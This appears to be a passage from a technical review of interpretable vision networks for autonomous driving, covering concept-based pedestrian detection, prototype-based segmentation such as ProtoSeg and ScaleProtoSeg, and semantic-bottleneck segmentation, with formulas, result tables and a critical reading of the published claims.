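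CPD detects a concept, such as "head", only if the latent representation lies within the critical distance of that concept's vector. An ordinary output layer instead multiplies the representation by a weight vector, so a representation far from every head in the training images can score very high for "head" if it lies in the right direction. CPD could still accept a strange image if the feature extraction maps it close enough to the head vector.

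There is also no vector for the background. A position belongs to the background if it lies outside all four balls. The four decisions are independent, so a position can count as both arm and torso.

### How training fills and clears the balls

In CPD, the labels assign every body-part position to a vector, so the cluster loss reduces the squared distance to that vector. This also prevents vectors from going unused, which can happen in PPD.

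The separation loss works in the opposite direction and applies to positions that don't belong to the part. For each of them it adds

$$\Big(\psi\,(\delta'-\Delta)\Big)^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad\psi=\exp\left(\ln(0.0001)\cdot\frac{\Delta-\delta^*}{\delta'-\delta^*}\right)$$

where $\delta'$ is a safety margin that Feifel sets to three times the critical distance. The weight $\psi$ is 1 at the critical distance and falls to 0.0001 at the margin. With a critical distance of 0.4 and therefore a margin of 1.2, a background position exactly on the boundary incurs a penalty of 0.64. At 0.2, well inside the ball, the penalty is 100. At 0.8, halfway between the boundary and the margin, it is only 0.000016. So although the formula names a wide margin, nearly all the pressure falls on positions inside the ball or just outside it.

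Feifel uses this loss twice, with a weight of 10 to separate each part from the background and a weight of 0.1 to separate the parts from one another. Training therefore penalises mistaking a lamp post for a leg far more than mistaking an arm for a torso, which is a sensible priority for autonomous driving.

### What a body-part map does to a detector

CPD's baseline is the same detector with an ordinary output layer for the body-part map. Feifel first compared this baseline with a detector that has no body-part map, using real images from Cityscapes. Neither detector uses concept vectors, so the comparison shows the effect of learning body parts alone.

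With the DLA feature extractor, the filtered log-average miss rate for clearly visible people nearby fell from 1.16% to 0.24% when only ghost detections counted as false alarms. When all false alarms counted, it rose from 2.18% to 3.03%. This second rate also rose with each of the other three feature extractors. With HRNet it went from 1.00% to 2.65%, or from about four missed people to eleven. Feifel attributes the increase to boxes with the wrong size or position, which do not count as ghost detections. The extra task may therefore reduce ghost detections while making the boxes less accurate.

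### CPD on rendered street scenes

Labelling body parts by hand is slow, but a program that renders artificial images can record which surface each pixel shows. Feifel therefore trained CPD mainly on SynPeDS (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022), a synthetic dataset of street scenes made with a physically based renderer for the safety analysis of pedestrian detectors. The dataset comes from KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on safeguarding AI in cars. All its images have object and box labels, and some also have body-part labels. Feifel used 9,885 images for training and 696 for validation. The validation images contain 11,700 pedestrians, of whom 2,083 are clearly visible within 24 metres and 2,207 are clearly visible between 24 and 48 metres.

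The table gives filtered log-average miss rates in percent for these two groups.

| Network | Nearby, ghosts only | Nearby, all false alarms | Farther, ghosts only | Farther, all false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with DLA | 2.71 | 3.76 | 1.95 | 3.29 |
| CPD with DLA | 2.44 | 3.45 | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| Baseline with HRNet | 3.24 | 4.69 | 1.79 | 3.22 |
| CPD with HRNet | 3.38 | 4.68 | 1.92 | 3.24 |

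Feifel's claim that CPD does better on all the proposed measures is true with DLA, but with HRNet, CPD is worse on three and better by 0.01 points on the fourth. None of the differences for nearby people is large. A difference of 0.27 points is about six people, and if the 2,083 pedestrians were a random sample, a miss rate of 2.5% would have a standard error of about 0.34 points.

Feifel also compares the networks' miss rates at single thresholds. If he allows one ghost detection per ten images, CPD misses 2.06% of the people nearby (43 people) and the baseline misses 2.26% (47 people). If he allows one false alarm of any kind per image, CPD misses more than the baseline, 1.92% (40 people) against 1.73% (36 people). Farther away, the baseline is better at both settings. At one false alarm per image, it misses 0.90% and CPD misses 1.38%. Feifel reasonably concludes that the choice of measure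 is important, but the nearby results are equally consistent with the two detectors performing about the same.

For nearby people, the quality of the body-part map hardly differs either. With DLA, the mean intersection over union is 90.96% for CPD and 90.00% for the baseline. With HRNet, it is 89.78% and 90.35%. These means match the scores for the individual parts only if they include the background as a fifth class with an overlap of nearly 100%. The average of the four body parts alone is 88.7% for CPD and 87.5% for the baseline with DLA, and 87.3% and 88.0% with HRNet. CPD's largest gain with DLA is on arms, from 82.82% to 85.12%. For people farther away, HRNet loses 4.5 points when Feifel replaces the ordinary layer with concept vectors.

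On synthetic images, then, the concept vectors cost little or nothing. Feifel takes this as evidence that interpretability does not necessarily reduce performance.

### The same network on real photographs

An earlier experiment on real images is less encouraging. In *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2023) trained the three kinds of detector on Cityscapes photographs, for which body-part labels also exist. On the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, the log-average miss rate was 9.6% without a body-part map, 9.0% with an ordinary map and 14.2% with CPD. Adding an hourglass module, which shrinks the feature grid and enlarges it again, lowered CPD's miss rate to 13.3%, still 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary map with the same module.

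Without the hourglass, CPD also failed to learn heads. Its overlap was 0.0%, against 75.2% with the ordinary layer, although it did slightly better on torsos and much better on arms. The paper doesn't explain the failure. The same design did learn heads from synthetic images, so a failed training run seems more likely than a limit of the method, but confirming that would have required a second run.

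Feifel's dissertation gives no results for CPD trained on labelled real images, so its claim about performance is based on rendered pedestrians. The only direct comparison on real training data shows a loss of about five points.

### ConDA: from rendered to real pedestrians

Most of the work with CPD tries to improve how detectors trained on rendered images perform on photographs. They do badly there because surfaces, light and postures differ. Since hand-labelled photographs are expensive, concept-based domain adaptation (ConDA) attempts to close this gap with labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones.

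In the first stage, CPD trains on the synthetic images alone. The second stage starts with three copies of the resulting network:

- The oracle stays fixed and predicts boxes and body parts for the real images. These predictions serve as substitute labels.
- The student learns from the true labels of the synthetic images and from the oracle's predictions on the real ones.
- The teacher receives no direct training. After every step, its weights move a little towards the student's, so it holds a running average of the student and changes more smoothly. The teacher becomes the finished detector.

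The oracle has no access to the true labels, so the student can learn its errors. ConDA limits this by using only confident predictions. If the oracle gives a pedestrian centre a probability above 0.6, the student learns it as a pedestrian. The student ignores areas with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.6, and learns those below 0.1 as background. Similar thresholds apply to body parts. The student then pulls its features at confident head positions in real images towards the head vector it uses for synthetic heads.

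The adaptation may also change the critical distance without moving any vector. During the second stage, Feifel updates the teacher's stored averages with real images, and those averages presumably include the mean and spread of the distances. In the example above, if the mean distance on real images were 1.1 instead of 1.0, the critical distance would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

The dissertation reports the following results for real images, in percent. The last column is the mean overlap of the body-part map, where higher is better.

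| Network | Nearby, ghosts only | Nearby, all false alarms | Farther, ghosts only | Farther, all false alarms | Body-part overlap, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, synthetic training | 11.74 | 19.79 | 19.73 | 25.82 | 47.88 |
| CPD, synthetic training | 9.98 | 17.44 | 17.53 | 25.70 | 60.07 |
| ConDA | 3.09 | 8.26 | 9.27 | 14.78 | 66.72 |
| Baseline, real labelled training | 0.24 | 3.03 | 3.58 | 5.70 | 74.94 |

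With all false alarms counted, the adaptation roughly halves the miss rate for people nearby, from about 73 missed out of 416 to about 34. A detector trained with real labels misses about 13, so the gap is still large for a group that Feifel selected because missing them is dangerous. The 2023 paper's claim that ConDA nearly matches state-of-the-art detectors is overstated. ConDA's log-average miss rate in that paper is 23.0%, against 9.0% for the best network trained with real labels in the comparison.

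ConDA also relies on some real labels, because Feifel again used the labelled Cityscapes validation images to choose the best checkpoint. A developer without labelled photographs could not do this and would probably get a somewhat worse detector.

### How much the concept vectors contribute

The 2023 paper emphasises an improvement of 16.6 points over a plain detector trained on synthetic images. Its tables let readers divide this gain into steps.

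| Network | Log-average miss rate on real images | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain detector, synthetic training | 39.6 | |
| with an ordinary body-part map and hourglass | 35.6 | 4.0 |
| with concept vectors in place of the ordinary layer (CPD) | 34.0 | 1.6 |
| with altered textures and a slow start to training | 28.7 | 5.3 |
| with self-training on unlabelled real images (ConDA) | 23.0 | 5.7 |

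The concept vectors account for the smallest gain, 1.6 points, and this gain depends on the hourglass. Without it, CPD had a miss rate of 41.0%, higher than the ordinary map's 36.4% and the plain detector's rate.

The texture step pastes random textures onto backgrounds and body parts so that the network has to rely more on shape. On its own, this step reduced the miss rate to 32.0%. Starting with a low learning rate and gradually raising it increased the miss rate to 39.4% when used alone, and helped only in combination with the textures. Feifel and colleagues do not report a run in which the ordinary map is trained with the same textures or the same self-training, so it remains open whether ConDA needs concept vectors to find pedestrians.

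The evidence for concept vectors is much stronger for the body-part map. When networks trained on synthetic images were tested on real ones, the overlap for torsos rose from 19.1% with the ordinary layer to 51.6% with concept vectors. It rose from 20.3% to 43.8% for arms, from 46.4% to 54.6% for heads, and from 57.9% to 60.9% for legs. The dissertation reports a similar advantage of about 12 points in the mean. These gaps are far larger than any difference in miss rate on synthetic images. Torsos in photographs seem to fall in roughly the right part of the latent space more often when training has forced rendered torsos into a tight cluster.

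### Does the body-part map explain the boxes?

CPD's output shows a box around a pedestrian, with coloured areas inside it for head, torso, arms and legs. The architecture gives no basis for concluding that the network reported the pedestrian because it found these parts. *Leveraging Interpretability* calls the box prediction "non-interpretable" in its abstract and describes it as a complement to the segmentation. Feifel acknowledges in his dissertation that no module assembles pedestrians from segmented parts.

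One connection between the map and the boxes is that both branches use the same feature extraction, so learning body parts changes the features available to the centre head. It is therefore plausible that the centre head uses information about legs and torsos, but it doesn't have to. In Feifel's diagram, the concept branch also appears to have its own convolutional layer before it computes distances. If so, the tidy clusters are made up of vectors that the centre head never receives.

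The other connection is a rule, applied after the network has finished, that rejects any box in which the map shows no body part. This makes the map part of the reason a box is kept, but the constraint is weak, since a single pixel mislabelled as a leg is enough to keep a false box on a lamp post. The rule also can't add a box where the map shows a head and a torso but the centre head detected no one. The baseline uses the same rule, so the rule isn't an advantage of concept vectors.

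Feifel doesn't report how many boxes the rule rejects or how often the two branches disagree. His overlap score doesn't provide either figure, because he removes predictions outside the pedestrians being scored, so a network that labelled parts of every lamp post as legs could still get a high score.

The experiments offer some indirect evidence that the branches are fairly independent. The CPD network with an overlap of 0.0% for heads still found pedestrians. At one false alarm per image, it missed 4.9% of the people in the reasonable subset, only one point more than the detectors without this problem, so its boxes didn't depend on the head concept. Similarly, in the synthetic-to-real experiment with the hourglass, concept vectors raised the quality of the map by 13.6 points but lowered the miss rate by only 1.6.

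Other researchers have used post-hoc methods to connect body parts more directly to a detector's output. Haselhoff, Kronenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge*, fit a second model that reproduces a detector's confidence from the presence of parts such as torso, hand and foot, then breaks the confidence down into a contribution from each. In one example, the detector gives a partly hidden person a confidence of 0.00, and the second model gives 0.03. *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* estimates how much each body part matters to a detector from repeated runs on simulated street scenes. Both methods may be wrong about the network, but they start from the detection that needs explaining. Applying the relevance assessment to CPD's boxes would test whether the centre head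 relies on the parts in the map.

CPD's map is easier to defend as a check than as an explanation. If the map shows a head and legs where there is no box, or a box contains almost no body parts, the car could treat the area with caution, and an engineer could collect such cases for inspection. Keser (2023), in *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors Using Domain Invariant*, uses a separate model for this kind of check. It cuts out each detected object, scores concepts such as arm and leg, uses the scores to classify the object, and compares the result with the detector's. A separate model takes more computing time than an extra branch but is less likely to make the same errors as the detector. CPD's branches share nearly all their layers, so both could mistake a mannequin for a person.

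CPD's map is interpretable, but its boxes are not, because the network doesn't compute them from the parts. Feifel proposes this as future work and suggests using graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them, to join a head, a torso and legs into one person. Segmentation doesn't have this problem because the labelled map is itself the output, and the distances that produce it can serve as its explanation.

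## Segmentation experiments with prototypes taken from training images

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so a prototype-based explanation has to cover every pixel too. ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype, which would show that a street scene contains a wheel somewhere, but not which pixels belong to the car. *ProtoSeg* (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the similarity scores at every position and classifies each position separately. Each prototype also comes with a patch of a training image, unlike Feifel's prototypes for pedestrian detection.

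### From similarity maps to a labelled street

ProtoSeg uses the feature extractor of DeepLabv2, an ordinary segmentation network from 2017, to turn the image into a coarse grid of latent representations with 64 numbers each. For Cityscapes, it has ten prototypes for each of the 19 classes, or 190 in total.

The network compares every latent representation with every prototype, using ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity. This produces 190 similarity maps, each showing where in the image one prototype matches. At every position, the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the 190 similarities. The weights start at 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, as in ProtoPNet.

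Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only three prototypes, and that a position on a car's wheel has similarities of 3.0 and 0.5 to the two car prototypes and 1.0 to the road prototype. The car score is 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 and the road score is 1.0 − 0.5 × 3.5 = −0.75, so the position counts as car. Finally, the program interpolates the coarse map of class scores up to the size of the image, as DeepLabv2 does. In the paper's examples, the outlines are roughly right but fine details can be wrong.

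To display an explanation, the program colours each pixel according to its most similar prototype and shows that prototype's training patch in the same colour. The result looks like the body-part map of Feifel's concept-based detector but is made without part labels, so the viewer has to decide what each colour stands for.

### The diversity loss

Ten prototypes for "car" are of little use if they all respond to the same part of the car. To measure this overlap, Sacha and colleagues marked the 5% of positions where each prototype responded most strongly, then computed the intersection over union of the marked areas for every pair of prototypes in a class. With ordinary training on Cityscapes, the average was 58%.

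They introduced a diversity loss to reduce it. For each prototype $p_j$ of a class, the loss considers only the positions that the labels assign to that class. It turns the squared distances at these positions into weights that add up to 1:

$$v_j(i)=\frac{\exp\left(\|z_i-p_j\|^2\right)}{\sum_{i'}\exp\left(\|z_{i'}-p_j\|^2\right)}$$

The Jeffreys divergence then measures how much the weights of two prototypes differ. It is zero if they are identical:

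$$D(v_j,v_k)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\big(v_j(i)-v_k(i)\big)\ln\frac{v_j(i)}{v_k(i)}$$

For a class with $K$ prototypes, the loss is the average of $e^{-D}$ over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{class}}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}e^{-D(v_j,v_k)}$$

It is 1 if all the maps are the same and approaches 0 as they become less alike. Training adds 0.25 times its average over all classes to the usual penalty for wrong labels.

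Suppose a car covers four positions of the grid, and prototype A matches the roof while prototype B matches the wheels:

| Position | Squared distance to A | Weight for A | Squared distance to B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, left | 0 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Roof, right | 0 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Front wheel | 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Rear wheel | 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.06 |

The divergence is 1.52 and the loss is $e^{-1.52}$, or 0.22. If B also matched the roof, the two columns of weights would be the same and the loss would be 1. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by moving one of the prototypes to another part of the car.

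In the printed formula, the weights are largest where the prototype is farthest away, although the paper describes them as measuring where it is active. This makes no difference in the example because the two maps mirror each other. But suppose the car covers ten positions, each prototype matches a different one exactly, and all other distances are 4. The loss as printed is then 0.65, as if the prototypes overlapped heavily. With a minus sign before the distances, it would be 0.03. The follow-up paper on ScaleProtoSeg, described below, prints the same formula. The measured overlap did fall, so either the programs contain the minus sign or the printed version works well enough.

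On Cityscapes, the overlap fell from 58% to 24% and the mean intersection over union rose from 61.6% to 67.2%. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, the overlap fell from 48% to 27% and the mean intersection over union rose from 69.6% to 72.1%. This is a rare case in which a change meant to improve the explanation also improved accuracy considerably, although the comparison seems to use only one training run for each setting.

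The result may also help explain why Feifel found the four prototypes of his pedestrian detector hard to tell apart. Sacha and colleagues likewise describe their prototypes without the diversity loss as indistinguishable. Feifel's regulariser favours equal distances from a pedestrian to all prototypes, which is nearly the opposite of what the diversity loss does. However, he couldn't have used the diversity loss without changes, because it needs an object that covers several positions, and his detector compares prototypes with a single centre position per pedestrian.

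### Tying prototypes to patches and removing some

Training starts with a warm-up that updates only the prototypes and the last part of the feature extractor. The optimiser then adjusts everything except the weights of the last layer. Sacha and colleagues dropped the cluster and separation losses as redundant, probably because segmentation labels already give the class of every position.

The prototypes are then projected onto training patches, as in ProtoPNet. Two of the 190 were projected onto the same patches as others, so 188 remained. The last layer is tuned briefly before and after pruning, which removes prototypes that aren't specific to their class.

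| Completed stage | Mean intersection over union on Cityscapes | Prototypes left |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 31.45 | 190 |
| Training of all layers but the last | 65.38 | 190 |
| Projection onto patches | 67.24 | 188 |
| Pruning and final tuning | 67.23 | 128 |

Projection, the stage that attaches an image to each prototype, did not reduce accuracy, and neither did removing nearly a third of the prototypes. However, pruning can remove too many prototypes from some classes. In a later rerun of ProtoSeg, it left "rider" with only one prototype of its own, so an explanation for a cyclist can't separate the head from the torso.

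### ScaleProtoSeg: four scales and groups

A car can fill much of the image at ten metres and cover only a few dozen pixels at a hundred. *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2024) adapts ProtoSeg to this variation in size. DeepLabv2 ends its feature extraction with four parallel branches, each covering a wider area around a position than the one before, and adds up their outputs. The paper's model, ScaleProtoSeg, keeps the outputs separate and learns three prototypes per class for each branch, or 12 per class and 228 for Cityscapes. The diversity loss applies only within each scale, so prototypes at different scales may still respond to the same part.

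After projection, a second training phase combines the prototypes of each class into three groups. The response of a group is a weighted geometric mean of the similarities $s_m$:

$$g=\prod_m s_m^{\,w_m}\qquad\text{with}\quad w_m\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_m w_m=1$$

If two prototypes each have a weight of 0.5 and a similarity of 4, the group's response is 4. If the similarities are 4 and 0.1, the response is only 0.63, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.05. A group therefore responds strongly only where all its important members match. The last layer uses these groups instead of single prototypes.

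A group that combined all 12 prototypes of a class would explain very little. A further loss therefore penalises the entropy of the weights, which is high when many prototypes share the weight evenly. After training, the program sets weights below 0.05 to zero. On Cityscapes, these two steps reduced the average group from 5.8 prototypes to 3.4 and the total in use from 132 to 111, with no change in accuracy.

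### Accuracy on Cityscapes

| Network | Pretraining | Validation images | Test images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | COCO | 71.40 | 70.40 | none |
| ProtoSeg | COCO | 55.35 | 56.77 | not reported |
| ProtoSeg | ImageNet | 67.23 | 67.04 | 128 |
| ScaleProtoSeg | ImageNet | 68.97 | 68.52 | 111 |

The scores are mean intersection over union in percent. ScaleProtoSeg's validation score is an average over three training runs, while its test score and the number of prototypes come from the best run. Grouping simplified the explanation but lowered that run's score by 0.8 points, from 70.0% to 69.2%.

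The prototype networks trail DeepLabv2 by 4.2 and 2.4 points on the validation images and by 3.4 and 1.9 points on the test images. The abstract of *ProtoSeg* calls its accuracy comparable to that of baseline methods, which is generous for a gap of four points. The test results make this evidence somewhat stronger than Feifel's, because Cityscapes withholds the test labels and nobody can use them to pick a checkpoint. Porta and colleagues also trained ProtoSeg three times and got an average of 67.5%. The spread was 0.2 points for ProtoSeg and 0.25 for their own network, so their improvement of 1.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

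The comparison with DeepLabv2 is less clean because its feature extractor had already been trained to segment COCO photographs, whereas the better prototype networks started from ImageNet, which only teaches a network to classify whole images. When ProtoSeg also started from COCO, it fell 16 points behind. Sacha and colleagues suspect that a network trained for segmentation mainly extracts features such as object borders, which make poor prototypes. They also left out DeepLab's post-processing, which could recover some accuracy. Neither paper reports Cityscapes results for DeepLabv2 trained from ImageNet with the same settings, which would be the obvious control. If COCO helps DeepLabv2, as seems likely, the prototypes themselves reduce accuracy by less than the difference shown in the table.

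Results on other datasets vary a lot. On Pascal VOC, both prototype networks reach about 72%, against 77.7% for DeepLabv2. On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes, ScaleProtoSeg scores 34.2%, slightly above DeepLabv2's published 34.0%, and ProtoSeg scores 29.7%. On the larger COCO-Stuff, ScaleProtoSeg trails DeepLabv2 by 5.2 points. Porta and colleagues think that separate scales help most in images with great depth, which would suit street scenes.

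ScaleProtoSeg's speed could be a problem in a car. On Cityscapes, it ran at 5.1 iterations per second, compared with 52.5 for ProtoSeg. Porta and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the grouping step and believe better parallel code would fix it.

### How readable the prototypes are

Porta and colleagues also tried to score interpretability with three measures, using the five Cityscapes classes that have part labels. Consistency is high when a prototype responds to the same labelled part in different images. Stability is high when slight noise in an image doesn't move the response to another part. The third measure counts the prototypes with a noticeable weight in the decision for a class.

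| Network | Consistency | Stability | Active prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSeg | 34.5 | 27.0 | 134 |
| ScaleProtoSeg | 31.1 | 32.5 | 13 |

Their claim of better interpretability overall holds for two of the three measures, but ScaleProtoSeg does worse on consistency. Both networks score only about a third on the first two measures, so most prototypes don't seem to match a single part that a person would name. Some may follow sensible patterns that span several labelled parts, such as the edge of a car.

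ProtoSeg has 134 active prototypes per class, about as many as the whole network contains, including those of the other 18 classes. The tuning stages were supposed to drive the negative weights in the last layer towards zero but hardly changed them. The layer's weights start with an average size of 0.526, and Porta and colleagues measured 0.523 in the trained network. A complete explanation of why a pixel counts as car would therefore list its similarity to a few car prototypes and its lack of similarity to more than a hundred others, but the coloured display omits the second part. In ScaleProtoSeg, the average weight is 0.071, so the display omits far less.

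The figures in the two papers look more convincing than the scores. ProtoSeg shows four prototypes for "person". One responds to legs, another to the torso and another to the border between the person and the background. In ScaleProtoSeg, the three groups for "person" cover the head, the feet and the main body, and those for "car" cover the bottom, the top and the main body. The group for the top of the car relies mostly on a prototype of the finest scale and seems to respond more to distant cars.

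Neither paper's examples include road, although it fills a large part of most street images. Road doesn't have distinct parts like a car does, so the diversity loss may separate its prototypes by distance, shadow or lane markings, or by nothing a person would recognise. Examples of road prototypes would be more useful than more examples of wheel prototypes, because an autonomous car has to identify where it can drive.

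ScaleProtoSeg labelled a calf in a Pascal VOC image as a sheep. The maps showed all three sheep groups responding to the animal, and the two strongest relied on the same fine-scale prototype for woolly texture. The cow prototypes either represented parts that weren't visible or also responded to texture. An engineer could guess from this that the network relies too much on texture and look for more cases, though the guess would still need testing.

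### Class centres without an explanation

Many segmentation papers use "prototype" to mean something simpler, the average latent representation of a class. *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single learned vector per class in an ordinary last layer with ten prototypes of this kind, which act as cluster centres. Training divides the pixels of a class roughly equally among its ten centres and moves each centre slightly towards the average representation of its pixels. A new pixel gets the class of the nearest centre.

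This improved every network they tried on Cityscapes, including two built on transformers, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another:

| Network | Ordinary last layer | Ten centres per class |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| HRNet | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| Swin (transformer) | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| SegFormer (transformer) | 80.7 | 81.3 |

The main purpose is accuracy. Zhou and colleagues do mention better interpretability as a side benefit and show a picture in which three centres divide up people and cars, but they don't measure it. In one respect, their network is easier to follow than ProtoSeg, because a single centre decides the class of each pixel. What it lacks is an image to show for that centre, which averages over a great many pixels. They suggest themselves that tying the centres to real pixels or regions would make the network more interpretable. Since projection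 cost ProtoSeg nothing, it would be worth trying here. (Their published code is also called ProtoSeg, which has nothing to do with Sacha's network.)

*Prototypical Pseudo Label Denoising and Target Structure Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProDA, which uses scenes from a computer game to train a network to segment real streets, much as Feifel later did with rendered pedestrians. A first network predicts substitute labels for the real images, but many of them are wrong. ProDA corrects them during training with prototypes, which are the centres of each class computed from the real images. It reduces the probability of a label if the pixel lies far from that class's centre. For example, suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.6 for "pole" and 0.4 for "sign", and the distances give weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12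 and 0.32, so the label changes to "sign". The finished network does not use the prototypes in its decisions.

This correction raised the score on Cityscapes from 45.6% to 52.3%, and the complete method reached 57.5%, compared with 36.6% without adaptation. But the centres only correct labels during training, and Zhang and colleagues present them as a training aid. An ordinary last layer classifies the pixels, so the distances to the centres wouldn't explain its output. ProDA and Zhou's network both produce tidy clusters in the latent space, which can make a network more accurate even if nobody can interpret them.

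### The gap in 2026

Research on explanatory prototypes for segmentation has moved slowly. *PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala et al., preprint, September 2026) still names ProtoSeg and ScaleProtoSeg as the existing networks of this kind, and both rely on a feature extractor from 2017. *Center-guided Classifier for Semantic Segmentation of Remote Sensing Images* (2025) applies a similar idea to aerial photographs, linking its prototypes to training patches and using ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Transformers with explanatory prototypes exist for classifying whole images, and *ProtoMask* (2025) lists ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT as examples. There seems to be no counterpart for segmentation yet.

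The size of the accuracy gap therefore depends on the comparison. On the Cityscapes validation images, ScaleProtoSeg scores 2.4 points below DeepLabv2 and about 12 below SegFormer with Zhou's class centres. On ADE20K, it matches DeepLabv2 but is almost 29 points behind the 63.0% that *DINOv3* (2025) reports for a large transformer with a separately trained decoder. Most of the larger gaps come from the older feature extraction, not the prototypes. A developer choosing a network for a car would still have to accept these gaps, at least until someone builds prototypes into a modern network and measures the loss of accuracy there.

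Adamczyk and colleagues avoid this drawback by leaving the trained network as it is. PiPS rotates the axes of the latent space and the weights of the last layer together, which keeps every class score the same. For example, a latent representation of (3, 1) and class weights of (2, 0) give a score of 6. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the vectors become (2.83, −1.41) and (1.41, −1.41), and the score is still 4 + 2 = 6. PiPS is trained to find a rotation in which each axis responds to a small, compact area of the image. For a predicted region, it then shows where the most active axes respond most strongly, next to training patches that produce a strong response on the same axes.

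The preprint calls this post-hoc, but the rotated layer computes exactly what the original did, so Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere doesn't apply to it. The explanation can still mislead, because the display shows only a few axes, although all of them contribute to the score, and because viewers may misread the patches. In a survey, 26 people rated the patches' resemblance to the image 3.15 out of 5 on average, barely above neutral.

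PiPS scores 85.7% on Pascal VOC, the same as its base network, DeepLabV3, and the preprint compares this with about 72% for the two prototype networks. Those networks build on the weaker DeepLabv2, so in a fair comparison, built-in prototypes lower the score on this dataset by just under six points. PiPS has no image results for street scenes, and it works only with networks whose last layer is a plain weighted sum. Many recent transformer decoders, including the kind used with DINOv3, don't end in such a layer.

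## Segmentation and lane experiments with named concepts

Viewers don't have to guess what named concepts mean, as they do with ProtoSeg's prototypes, but the boxes in Feifel's pedestrian detector needn't depend on its concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019) makes the segmentation of street scenes depend on named concepts by inserting a narrow layer, the semantic bottleneck, into an ordinary network. Each channel of this layer represents one labelled concept, such as "wheel" or "skin", and has one value at each position in the latent space. The later layers receive only these channels, so the network has to use them to identify road, car and person.

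*Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) repeated the experiment on a second network and proposed a measure of how readable the channels are.

### Seventy channels for a street

The starting point is PSPNet, a segmentation network that extracts features in several stages, adds summaries of larger areas in a "pyramid" module and then classifies each position. Losch and colleagues built the bottleneck in two steps. They first kept the trained PSPNet fixed and taught the new layer to predict concepts from its latent representations $z$. Each channel is a plain weighted sum:

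$$c_k=w_k\cdot z+b_k$$

They then put the layer into the network and retrained all later layers on Cityscapes, keeping the bottleneck and all earlier layers fixed. An advantage of this order, which the papers don't emphasise, is that the optimiser can't change the "wheel" channel in the second step into something more useful for segmentation but largely unrelated to wheels.

The concept labels come from Broden+, a photo dataset with pixel labels for 351 parts and 26 materials. Losch and colleagues picked 70 of these concepts by hand, 59 parts and 11 materials. They excluded concepts at the level of the Cityscapes classes, such as "car", because a channel for one of these would only move the segmentation to an earlier layer.

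The part concepts cover the classes unevenly. There are 14 parts for a person, including the eyebrows, nine for a car, and only one, "crosswalk", for road. Pavements, fences and traffic signs are Cityscapes classes but have no parts, so the network must recognise them indirectly, for example from materials.

### The cost depends on where the layer sits

The 2021 paper reports these results on the Cityscapes validation images as mean intersection over union, in percent. MS-OCRNet is a newer network that combines several image scales.

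| Position of the 70 channels | Channels they replace | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| After stage 3 | 512 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| After stage 5 | 2,048 | not tested | 77.3 |
| After the pyramid module | 4,096 | 74.7 | not tested |

In the best case, replacing 1,024 channels with 70 lowers the score by 0.2 points, about as much as ProtoSeg's score varied between training runs. With MS-OCRNet, the drop is 1.4 to 2.3 points. The baselines are fairer than in most of the prototype experiments because Losch and colleagues trained them with their own set-up. However, the later layers of the bottleneck versions got 60 more passes through the training data, and neither paper reports repeated runs.

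Placing the bottleneck after stage 4 reduces accuracy the least, but the concepts also explain less there. The remaining stage of layers, the pyramid module and the classifier can still combine the 70 maps over large areas in ways nobody can follow. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos et al., 2020) criticises the design because the path from the readable bottleneck to the output is highly non-linear and hard to study.

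Moving the bottleneck layer closer to the output leaves less computation between the concepts and the prediction, but it also lowers accuracy. In the 2019 experiments, a bottleneck just before the final layer reached 65.1%, against 76.2% for a PSPNet that had the same extra training. So the claim that semantic bottlenecks preserve accuracy holds in the middle of the network but not just before the final layer, where a person could most easily follow the remaining arithmetic.

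### How few concepts are enough

Losch and colleagues also varied the number of concepts in 2019, with the bottleneck after the pyramid module.

| Concepts | Mean intersection over union | Pixels with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | 76.4 | 95.7 |
| 162 | 76.0 | 95.7 |
| 70 | 72.8 | 94.3 |
| 36 | 65.1 | 93.3 |
| 6 | 26.0 | 82.1 |

They conclude that performance is "fairly robust" to the number of concepts. The share of correct pixels supports this, but the mean over classes drops by more than 11 points when the number of concepts falls from 377 to 36, so performance on some of the smaller classes must drop sharply.

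They also compared concepts relevant to streets with irrelevant ones from the same collection. Relevant concepts gave better results in small sets, but the difference was negligible at 86 concepts. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the names matter, because a network that can segment a street from 86 concepts unrelated to streets must be using the channels as general-purpose measurements, regardless of their labels.

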